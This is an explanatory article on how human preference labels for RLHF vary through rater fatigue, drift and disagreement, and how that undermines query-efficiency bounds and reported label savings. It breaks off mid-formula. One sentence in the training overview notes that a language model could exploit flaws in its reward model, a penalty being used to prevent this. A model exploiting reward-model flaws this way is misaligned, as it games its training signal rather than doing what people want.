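# Rater fatigue, drift and disagreement as limits on the efficient use of human feedback

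## How human feedback is collected and how raters vary

Human feedback is people's judgements of an AI system's output, which developers use to train or test the system. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The person judging is called a *rater* (or annotator, labeller or crowd worker), one question put to one rater is a *query*, and the recorded answer is a *label*.

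Labels cost money, so some theorists study how few are needed to learn what people want. They mostly assume that raters are interchangeable and make random mistakes, but real raters contradict themselves, get tired, change their standards and want different things.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

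The label doesn't show whether the rater knew the right name, liked the caution, or just preferred the longer text, because the training record holds only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. Some interfaces collect more detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic's researchers still reduced each answer to a win or loss before training on it.

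Developers next train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. They typically replace a language model's last layer with a part that outputs a single number, then adjust the whole network until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than the responses they beat. Finally, the language model being trained writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it could otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the same pairs of responses.

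In the reinforcement learning stage, no person reads the responses that shape the model. The reward model scores them in place of the raters and reproduces whatever habits the raters had. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrasing in AI-written prose, warns that if raters favour a construction even slightly, training can turn that preference into a strong habit in the model.

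A developer could ask for scores instead. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rater might give the Zuma answer 10 and the Ramaphosa answer 85. These scores carry more information than a choice because they show how far apart the responses are. But people use scales differently. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions fitted images, and the average correlation between two people's scores was about 0.65. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a rater who takes 20 points off everything still picks the same winner.

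Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared them with global scores for ranking AI models, taking the scores from standard benchmark metrics. Global scores gave more reliable overall rankings. Pairwise comparisons were better at spotting strong models with low overall scores, but needed more data when ties were frequent.

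### Where people still judge

AI models now do much of the preference labeling. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from 1 dollar to more than 10, and an AI label less than a cent. Of the four open preference datasets in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, AI models judged the two largest, with 61,000 and 270,000 pairs, and human raters judged the other two, with 7,000 and 22,000.

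People are still part of the process, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. According to Lambert, AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for teaching models to follow instructions, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed for benchmarks and their correct answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it, so it is hard to know how much of each kind of data a given company uses.

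Human choices are also used to rank finished models. On the website Arena, visitors vote between responses from two anonymous models, and Arena invites each visitor to cast as many votes as they like, according to its *FAQ*.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about human and AI data, which holds that human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. If that is right, human labels are well worth collecting, because more labels reduce the noise but not the bias. But whether the rule holds depends on what kind of noise raters produce.

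### The Bradley–Terry model and i.i.d. noise

Both reward models and Arena's rankings rely on a formula from 1952, the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assigns every response a reward $r$, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With a reward gap of 0, the rater picks A half the time. With a gap of 1, the chance is 2.718/3.718, or 73%. With a gap of 3, it is 20.09/21.09, or 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training reverses the calculation by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

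The formula depends only on the rewards of the two responses. For any given pair, it therefore gives every rater the same probability of preferring one response to the other, whether they answer first thing in the morning or at the end of a long afternoon.

This is a version of *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) *noise*. Errors are independent if one wrong answer doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, and identically distributed if the chance of error is the same whoever answers and whenever they do. In the simplest case, every label has the same accuracy *p*, the probability that it matches the answer the developer is looking for. Under the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy varies with the gap but is the same for every rater on a given pair.

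The assumption is attractive because such errors cancel out. If each label is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three labels is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right about 98%.

When a rater breaks the formula's assumption, the resulting errors distort the fitted reward. Suppose two responses have a true reward gap of 3, and a rater answers half the queries properly and clicks at random on the rest. This rater picks the better response 73% of the time, which is what the formula predicts for a gap of 1, so the fitted rewards will show a mild preference where there was a strong one. *Lecture 8* in Lambert's course makes the broader point that the single reward number also reflects the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the comparison.

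### How to measure agreement

The obvious check on raters is to give two of them the same items. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which their labels match. It is easy to compute and easy to misread. Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: acceptable** | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| **Rater 1: unacceptable** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
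| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 80 responses, which sounds respectable. But each of them marks 88% of responses as acceptable. Two people who did that at random, without reading a word, would agree on 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 of the responses, or about 79%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

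$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.05$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These raters' kappa is close to 0, and they hardly ever agree on which responses are unacceptable, though those presumably matter most. If both raters had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. In pairwise comparisons, raters do use the two labels about equally often when the interface shuffles which response appears on the left.

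Agreement between raters can be modest in practice. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, partly because the raters used the labels at different rates. One rater chose "neutral" most often, and another found the most contradictions.

For scores on a scale, a common measure is the *intraclass correlation*. This is the share of the variance in scores (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from differences between the items:

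$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{rater variance} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

Suppose that on the 0–100 scale the items account for a variance of 300, the raters' severity for 100, and everything else for 100. The intraclass correlation is then 300/500, or 0.6. A second version leaves out severity, because a uniformly harsh rater still puts the items in the right order, and gives 300/400, or 0.75. Both versions are correct. The second suits a developer who needs only a ranking, but the first suits one who needs to know whether a response passes a fixed mark, because severity can change that result.

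The same raters can appear to agree well or poorly depending on the measure used. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, includes scores by three people for the same 300 items. Each pair gave identical scores on 46% to 53% of the items, but the ordinary correlation between their scores was about 0.7, and 78% to 82% of the scores were within one point of each other.

High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, either. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They object to treating agreement as proof of quality, because raters can all misread the instructions in the same way. Adding more raters who share the misreading would only make the wrong labels seem more reliable.

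### Four ways for labels to vary

An invented example helps show what agreement figures hide. Three raters, Ines, Marek and Ruth, compare chatbot responses for two weeks. Each works ten sessions of 100 queries, so together they produce 3,000 labels. Their supervisor has mixed in some repeated queries and check queries with a known answer.

When Ines sees 50 queries twice in the same session, she answers 40 of them the same way both times and reverses her answer on the other ten. The reversals show no pattern by day or time, but most occur when the two responses are close in quality. This is *within-rater inconsistency*. Of the team's rating problems, it is the closest to the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

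*Fatigue* is a fall in accuracy or care within a session. Marek gets 90% of the check queries right in the first half hour and 70% in the last, and the next morning he is back at 90%. His late mistakes may also favour one kind of response. If he stops reading closely and picks the longer response, his errors all favour length and will not average out. Harvey and colleagues interviewed people who do this work, and several attributed errors to fatigue or to shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords.

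In the first week, Ruth prefers confident responses. Over the weekend she learns that several of them cited sources that do not exist, and from then on she favours responses that admit doubt. She is perfectly consistent within each week, but she answers 15 of the 50 queries she sees in both weeks differently, and 13 of those 15 changes are toward the more cautious response. Random slips would go in both directions. This is *drift*, a lasting change in a rater's standard between sessions, which rest does not reverse. Real projects are long enough for drift to occur. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries.

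*Disagreement* between raters can't be seen in a single person's labels. Suppose Ines wants short answers and Marek wants every step explained, and each would give the same verdict next month. For one pair of responses, Ines's reward gap is 3 in favour of the short one, and Marek's is 3 in favour of the long one. In an equal mix of their labels, each response wins half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0, as it would for two responses that nobody could tell apart.

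Raters sometimes disagree because the instructions are incomplete, rather than because their tastes differ. If the instructions never mention length, Ines and Marek may just have made different assumptions about it, and a better instruction would reduce their disagreement. But real data also contain stable differences between people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in a set of labels into variance components (the parts due to items, raters and so on). In its case study, it traces disagreement largely to lasting tendencies of individual raters and to pairs of raters who consistently agree or disagree with each other.

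The supervisor can tell these cases apart only because the team's records include names, times and repeated queries. The standard training record omits all three, leaving only a set of wins and losses that are not quite consistent. Repeated queries are the rarest of the three. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, reported whether raters gave the same answer twice.

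At Lambert's prices, the team's 3,000 labels would cost between $3,000 and $30,000 or more. If all the errors were i.i.d., the developer could calculate beforehand how many of those labels were needed to trust the answer, a number that theorists call the *query complexity*. This calculation is harder for this team. More labels from Ines will average out her slips, but more labels from Marek help less if he gives them at the end of the day, and each further week of Ruth's work moves the result toward her new standard.

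## Query-efficiency bounds and what they assume about raters

The simplest query-complexity calculation gives the number of labels of accuracy *p* that a majority vote needs to settle one question. Bounds for ranking thousands of responses or training a reward model rely on similar arithmetic and similar assumptions about raters.

### One question, many votes

With *n* votes, the right answer gets *pn* of them on average. The majority goes wrong only when the right answer's share drops from *p* to one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the average of independent answers can stray that far:

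$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2}$$

A developer who can accept an error probability of δ sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for *n*:

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{(2p-1)^2}$$

Cutting the error probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of votes needed. Low accuracy increases the number much more, because the formula divides by the square of 2*p* − 1, the margin between the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones. Labels that are right 55% of the time need about 80 times as many votes as labels that are right 95% of the time.

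The formula overestimates the number of votes needed. At an accuracy of 0.80 it gives 26 votes for a 1% error, but an exact calculation shows that 13 are enough. A developer can save more votes by stopping early. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a rule that updates the probability of each answer after every vote and stops once one of them reaches 1 − δ. In effect, voting ends when one answer has a large enough lead. At an accuracy of 0.80 a lead of four votes is enough, and reaching it takes fewer than seven votes on average.

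Another way to value a label is by the information it carries. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question is worth one bit. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, treat an unreliable answer as a message sent over a noisy line, which sometimes flips it on the way. Such a message carries at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

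At *p* = 0.5 this comes to zero, as it should, because the rater might as well toss a coin.

| Accuracy *p* | Votes for a 1% error, by Hoeffding's formula | Average votes with early stopping (upper bound) | Information per label, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 26 | 6.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 103 | 27 | 0.066 |
| 0.55 | 922 | 230 | 0.0072 |

Marek's fatigue shows how quickly the number of votes needed can rise. The formula gives 15 votes at his early accuracy of 90% and 58 at his late accuracy of 70%. Even the figure of 58 assumes that his late errors are independent.

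Independence between raters matters more here than equal accuracy. If raters differ in accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality still holds with their average accuracy in place of *p*, and a developer who knows which raters are more accurate can do better by weighting their votes. But if 5% of questions contain a trap that fools everyone, such as a confident citation of a source that doesn't exist, the majority will be wrong on those questions whether 12 people vote or 922.

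### Ranking many responses

Ranking 1,000 responses means identifying one order out of 1,000! possible ones. Identifying one of *n*! orders takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits, and an error-free comparison gives at most one bit, so a good sorting method needs about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 responses.

Repeating every comparison and taking the majority answer is an obvious but wasteful way to correct for errors. A longer list needs more comparisons, and an error in any of them could spoil the order, so the number of repeats per comparison has to grow with the list. Wang and colleagues prove that with any fixed average number of repeats, this method still has a real chance of failing however long the list gets. Repeating each comparison often enough to sort *n* items reliably takes on the order of *n* (log *n*)² comparisons in total.

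Better algorithms avoid the extra factor of log *n*, and Gu and Xu found exactly how many comparisons the best possible one needs. In terms of accuracy, the number is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-H(p)}+\frac{1}{(2p-1)\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

For long lists, this many comparisons are enough to recover the whole order with a probability of error that tends to zero, and no method can do so with noticeably fewer. The first fraction is the number of comparisons needed to gather enough information, since the order contains about *n* log₂ *n* bits and each answer supplies at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits. The second is the number needed to check the order. Even a developer who was given a finished ranking would have to test every pair of neighbours, and each test would need an error probability below about 1/*n* for all of them to come out right. Gu and Xu prove that the number of comparisons required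 is the sum of the two fractions, not just the larger one.

The algorithm first sorts a small random sample of the items to use as markers. It places each remaining item between two markers with a quick search that is occasionally wrong. It then makes careful comparisons within the short stretches between markers, and finally repairs the few items that landed in the wrong stretch. At an accuracy of 0.90, the bracketed constant is 2.28, compared with 6.21 for the best earlier algorithm. With this algorithm, sorting 1,000 responses would take about 23,000 comparisons at an accuracy of 0.90, about 44,000 at 0.80, and about 1.7 million at 0.55.

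These figures assume the same accuracy for every pair, which is hard to believe of real responses. In a long ranking, neighbours are close in quality, and under the Bradley–Terry model a reward gap of 0.2 gives an accuracy of just 0.55. For small gaps, Hoeffding's formula turns into

$$n \approx \frac{8\ln(1/\delta)}{(\text{reward gap})^2}$$

so each halving of the gap quadruples the votes. The same inverse square appears in the theory of reward learning below.

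### When the same error comes back

Gu and Xu define queries so that each has fresh randomness, even when it repeats an earlier pair. In *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018) study the opposite case. They imagine experts whose time is so expensive that each pair is compared only once. In their model, repeating a query would give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong, so repetition adds no information.

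It is then impossible to recover the exact order of a long list. A list of 1,000 responses has 999 pairs of neighbours in the true order, and at an accuracy of 0.90, about 100 of those pairs will have a wrong answer. No other comparisons can correct these errors. For any pair of neighbours, each of the other 998 responses is either better than both or worse than both, so the right answers to all the other comparisons are the same whichever neighbour is better.

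The ranking can still be close to the true order, though. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm for sorting *n* items when fewer than a quarter of comparisons are wrong. Very probably, no item ends up more than a constant multiple of log *n* places from its true position, and the sum of all displacements is at most a constant multiple of *n*. The average displacement therefore stays within a fixed limit however long the list is, and the limit on the worst displacement only doubles between a list of 1,000 and a list of a million. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor. A developer could probably use such a ranking to pick the best tenth of a large set of responses, but not to decide which of two close rivals is better.

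This result still assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, although an error on one pair persists if that pair is compared again. A response that wrongly loses one comparison will therefore usually win others that it should win. The guarantee does not cover raters who favour length, because a long response then gets the same undeserved help in many comparisons and can rank well above its proper place.

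Real raters make a mix of fresh and persistent errors. Ines, who reversed ten of her 50 repeated answers, clearly makes some fresh errors. On each of the other 40, she may have been right twice, or wrong twice for the same reason.

### How many labels a reward function needs

A ranking covers only the responses on its list, but a language model keeps writing new ones, so a reward model has to generalise to them. To make this manageable, theorists usually assume that the reward of a response is a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as its length or politeness. What people want is then described by *d* unknown weights, written as a vector θ, which have to be estimated from comparisons.

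Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts in a series of steps, with raters who compare two complete runs. Their algorithm collects all the pairs of runs before anyone labels them, and picks pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs didn't cover. Raters then label the whole set. The algorithm finds the weights that make their choices most probable, and computes the best policy (rule for acting) under those weights. With high probability, the reward of this policy is within ε of the best achievable if the number of labels is about

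$$N \approx \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

This bound leaves out logarithmic factors and factors for the length of the runs and the size of the features and weights. Halving the tolerated loss ε quadruples the number of labels needed, and so does doubling the number of features. The size of the agent's environment doesn't affect this number, because the agent can explore the environment without human help.

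The factor κ depends on the largest reward gap *g* that raters could face. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give it for the Bradley–Terry model as 2 + *eᵍ* + *e*⁻*ᵍ*, which is about 5 for a largest gap of 1 and about 150 for a largest gap of 5. Zhan and colleagues' bound contains κ squared, so the bound rises almost 900-fold between those two cases. κ grows this fast because large gaps are hard to measure from raters' choices. Raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, and it takes many labels to tell those percentages apart.

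A rater who never made a mistake would therefore show which response is better, but not by how much. The method estimates the size of the gap entirely from how often raters pick the worse response, so it is accurate only if they make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The half-careless rater described earlier would still make a gap of 3 look like a gap of 1 after a million labels.

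Zhan and colleagues ask about every pair they collect. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, try to skip the questions whose answers are predictable. In each round a prompt arrives and their algorithm proposes two responses. It measures how far the difference between them lies outside what earlier comparisons have covered, and requests a label only if this uncertainty is above a threshold. They prove that the total number of queries is about

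$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

again leaving out logarithms, and that it stays there however many rounds follow. Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best response and any response that is worse, over all possible prompts. The gap has to be greater than zero, and the developer has to know it in advance or try out several values.

A minimum gap is a strong assumption for language models, which can write many responses of almost equal quality. If the smallest gap is 0.01, then 1/Δ² is 10,000, and the guarantee may require more labels than any company would buy. Wu and Sun avoid this assumption and trade the number of queries against *regret*, the total reward lost during learning by not using the best policy. Their algorithm draws pairs of plausible reward models and requests a label when the two models differ enough.

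Ji and colleagues also built a practical version and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a stored set of 62,000 labelled pairs. It used about 32,000 of the labels and averaged 59.01 over six benchmarks, against 58.66 for ordinary training on all the labels, although it did worse on three of the six. Where it skipped a pair's label, it used the model's own prediction instead. Without these predicted labels, it scored at most 58.50 and used more real ones, so much of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover this version.

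In Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is a method that a computer can actually run, since the step in which Zhan and colleagues choose their pairs is computationally intractable in general. Their algorithm draws weights at random from the range that the data still allow, finds a good policy for those weights, and adds a comparison between runs to the data. It needs about

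$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds, with one label per round, to get within ε of the best policy. Compared with Zhan and colleagues' bound, this has one factor of κ fewer and one factor of *d* more, so it is lower when the number of features is smaller than κ.

A second version collects runs in batches and uses *experimental design*, the statistics of choosing informative measurements. From each batch it selects the comparisons that most reduce the volume of the region in which the true weights could lie. In the worst case this saves nothing, because earlier theorists proved that low regret can require a number of queries proportional to the number of rounds. It can help in favourable cases. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version did at least as well as the others with considerably fewer queries. The preferences in that test came from the task's built-in reward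 function. More recently, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proved a regret bound that tightens when the learning task is easier.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' experimental design rule can select the same pair several times, and it counts each repeat as new information. This is correct if the raters' errors are independent from one repeat to the next. If their error on that pair is persistent, the repeats cost money and add no information, but the algorithm's estimated uncertainty still shrinks.

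### The rater in the theorems

Zhan, Ji, Schlaginhaufen and their colleagues all assume a single vector of weights, so everyone who answers is taken to want the same thing. Ines, who wants short responses, and Marek, who wants long ones, don't fit that assumption. All three groups also assume they know the *link function*, the formula that turns a reward gap into a probability of choosing one response. Zhan and Schlaginhaufen use the Bradley–Terry formula, and Ji and colleagues allow other known curves as long as they never become completely flat. All three further assume that each answer is independent of the others, given the pair of responses, and that the weights and link function stay fixed for the whole project. Ruth's labels from before and after her change of mind would therefore go into one estimate as if she had held a single view throughout.

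The bounds also treat all queries as if they took raters the same time and effort. This matters most for algorithms that choose which pairs to label. Ji and colleagues' practical version requests a label when the model predicts a small gap between two responses. Many of those pairs will be near-ties, where people are least consistent and presumably slowest. Halving the number of labels may therefore save less than half of the raters' time.

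*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that algorithms which choose each comparison based on earlier answers need those answers immediately, whereas companies often collect labels in batches. It adds that such algorithms rely on preferences being reliable. Zhan and colleagues deal with the delay by putting all the labelling in one stage, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do so by sending out comparisons in batches.

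Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what happens when raters depart from the single shared objective. In each of *K* rounds, *M* raters compare the same two runs. An ideal rater would prefer the first run with some probability, and each real rater's probability may differ from that. Shi and colleagues add up the absolute differences for each rater over all the rounds, and call the limit on this sum ω. The raters' slips remain independent of one another, but their deviations from the ideal may all point the same way. The best achievable regret is then about

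$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. More raters reduce the first term. They do nothing for the second, and Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

Even small deviations matter. With 10,000 rounds and four raters, the first term is 50. If each rater's probabilities are off by half a percentage point on average, ω is also 50. Hiring 96 more raters would reduce the first term to 10 but leave ω at 50. As the number of rounds increases, a steady deviation adds to ω in proportion to *K*, while the first term grows only with the square root of *K*.

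A developer who ignores the deviations can lose far more. Shi and colleagues construct a worst case in which pooling all the labels as though they came from ideal raters leads to a loss of around ω√*K*, which would be 5,000 with these numbers. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving comparisons different weights. Real deviations may partly cancel, but the lower bound still shows that collecting more labels helps only up to a limit that depends on the raters.

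### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports the largest practical reduction in labels. According to its review, earlier methods for choosing queries had cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, had already shown that well-chosen queries improve a reward model with far fewer labels, but it kept the language model fixed. The 2026 algorithm trains both models as the labels come in.

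The team started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as coding, writing and science. For each prompt, an algorithm submits two responses and gets back one choice. The team compared four algorithms:

- *Offline* training is the standard procedure, and all its labels concern responses from the starting model.
- *Periodic* training does the same in stages, with new responses from the latest model after every 25,600 labels.
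- *Online* training adjusts the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 labels.
- *Information-directed exploration* is online training that also chooses which responses to ask about.

Models trained online were known to improve for a while and then collapse. In this method, the signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats another response, minus one half, so likely winners become more common and likely losers less common. The team found that adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

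The fourth algorithm chooses its questions by estimating where its reward model is uncertain. It uses 100 small networks attached to the reward model, each of which starts from different random values and makes its own prediction. They add less than 5% to the model's size. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Every small network predicts which response in each pair will be preferred, and the algorithm requests feedback on the pair for which the predictions vary most.

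One prompt asked whether the sentiment of a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Selecting pairs on which the networks' predictions vary is better than selecting pairs with a small predicted gap. If all 100 networks predict that either option is equally likely to be chosen, their predictions don't vary, and the algorithm doesn't select that pair. As a result, more labels go to preferences the model hasn't learned, and fewer go to ties that no label could settle.

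The team measured success by the win rate, the average probability that the rater would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. That is a measured result. The paper's more striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is a projection. The team fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

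$$w(n) = 1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where *n* is the number of labels and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. They then extended the curves until offline training with a billion labels matched the new algorithm with a million.

A billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 training prompts, so the result depends on the offline curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. It is also sensitive to the exponents. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that *b* is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340. The curve also approaches a win rate of 100%, which is unreachable with real raters. If people clicked at random on one query in ten, even a perfect model could not get past 95%.

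The experiment replaced human raters with a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It made each choice at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Its choices therefore reflected a single set of preferences, with independent errors and no fatigue or delay. The same simulator also scored the finished models.

Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to people, because the simulator is much larger than the models in training and its choices are correspondingly complex. This is a fair point about the simulator's preferences, but it has no bearing on the simulator's errors, which follow exactly the pattern that the theorems assume for raters.

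The experiment shows that a developer can get much more out of each label by updating the models continuously and choosing the questions well. All four algorithms learned from simulated choices with the same noise, so the gain doesn't depend on perfect answers. If people's errors were mostly random slips like Ines's, both offline training and the new algorithm would probably need more labels, but much of the tenfold advantage could remain.

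Other kinds of error might affect the two methods differently. Offline training can send out all its queries at once to as many raters as the company can hire. The new algorithm would need more than 300 rounds of 64 answers to reach 20,000 labels, with an update after each round. If the raters' standards changed over those rounds, they would change at the same time as the responses being judged, and the two effects could be confounded in the reward model. Offline training could avoid this by shuffling the queries.

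Using the simulator for the final scores can also hide its biases. If it favors long responses, a model that learns to write them gets a higher win rate, which looks like progress. With human raters, an efficient algorithm would presumably also pick up their shared biases faster. To predict how much of the saving would remain, a developer would need to know how much of the raters' error is random and how much is specific to particular raters, items or days.

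## Splitting rating error into its sources with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for dividing the variation in a set of scores among its sources, such as the items, the raters and the days they worked. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues first described it fully in a 1972 book. Testing organisations use it to decide how many people should mark an exam answer. A developer can use it to work out why ten labels from one rater are usually worth less than ten labels from ten raters.

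### From one error to several

The older classical test theory splits a score into a true score and an error, and defines the true score as the average over many repetitions under similar conditions. In *Generalizability Theory*, a guide for the Council of Europe, Verhelst (2004) objects that "similar" has no precise definition. If a student always takes tests in a noisy school, the noise lowers every score by about the same amount, so its effect counts as part of the true score, not as error. Similarly, if a developer's only rater is Ines, who always prefers short responses, brevity will look like quality however often she repeats her ratings.

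In generalizability theory, Cronbach and colleagues asked investigators to list the measurement conditions that could have been different. The *object of measurement* is whatever the investigator wants to tell apart, here the responses, or items. A *facet* is a set of conditions of one kind, such as raters or occasions. The investigator decides which raters and occasions would have been acceptable. An item's *universe score* is its average rating over all of them, and it replaces the true score as the quantity to estimate.

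A *G study* (generalizability study) first estimates how much variation comes from each source. It ideally uses a *crossed* design, in which every rater scores every item on every occasion. A *D study* (decision study) then uses those estimates to predict, without new data, how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters and occasions.

### Items, raters and occasions

The score that rater *r* gives to item *i* on occasion *o* is a sum of effects:

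$$X_{iro} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_r + \nu_o + \nu_{ir} + \nu_{io} + \nu_{ro} + \nu_{iro}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and every other term is a deviation that averages zero. The item effect is the quality of the response, the rater effect is the rater's severity, and the occasion effect covers days on which everybody scores higher or lower.

The next three terms are interactions. An item×rater effect occurs when Ines adds a few points to one response because it is short. An item×occasion effect occurs when a news story makes all the raters distrust one response for a day. A rater×occasion effect occurs when one rater is unusually harsh for a day. The last term, the *residual*, contains the three-way interaction and everything else, including slips.

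If these effects are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores:

$$\sigma^2_X = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_{ir} + \sigma^2_{io} + \sigma^2_{ro} + \sigma^2_{iro}$$

A G study estimates these seven variance components. For example, when two raters score the same items on different days, their scores share only the item effects, so the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the item variance. When one rater scores the items on two days, the two sets also share the item×rater effects, and the resulting increase in covariance estimates the item×rater variance.

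In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated photographs of unfamiliar faces twice. For dominance, the average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.62, but the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.37. Most of that gap must come from lasting personal views of particular faces. For gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, so personal views mattered much less.

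A developer who collects only one label from each rater for each item can't make this comparison, because the residual mixes taste with slips. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that separating them takes at least two sets of ratings from each rater.

In practice, analysts usually fit a statistical model or start from mean squares, the measures of variation in an analysis of variance. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the formulas. For items, with *nᵣ* raters and *nₒ* occasions, the estimate is

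$$\hat\sigma^2_i = \frac{MS_i - MS_{ir} - MS_{io} + MS_{iro}}{n_r n_o}$$

The subtraction removes the differences between items that arise only from the particular raters and days in the sample. Chance can make the result negative, and analysts then usually set it to zero.

### What ten queries can buy

Suppose a G study gives these invented components: 0.40 for items, 0.25 for item×rater, 0.05 for item×occasion and 0.30 for the residual. To predict the reliability of an average, a D study divides each source of error by the number of separate draws that the average contains. The *relative error variance*, which covers every error that can change the order of the items, is

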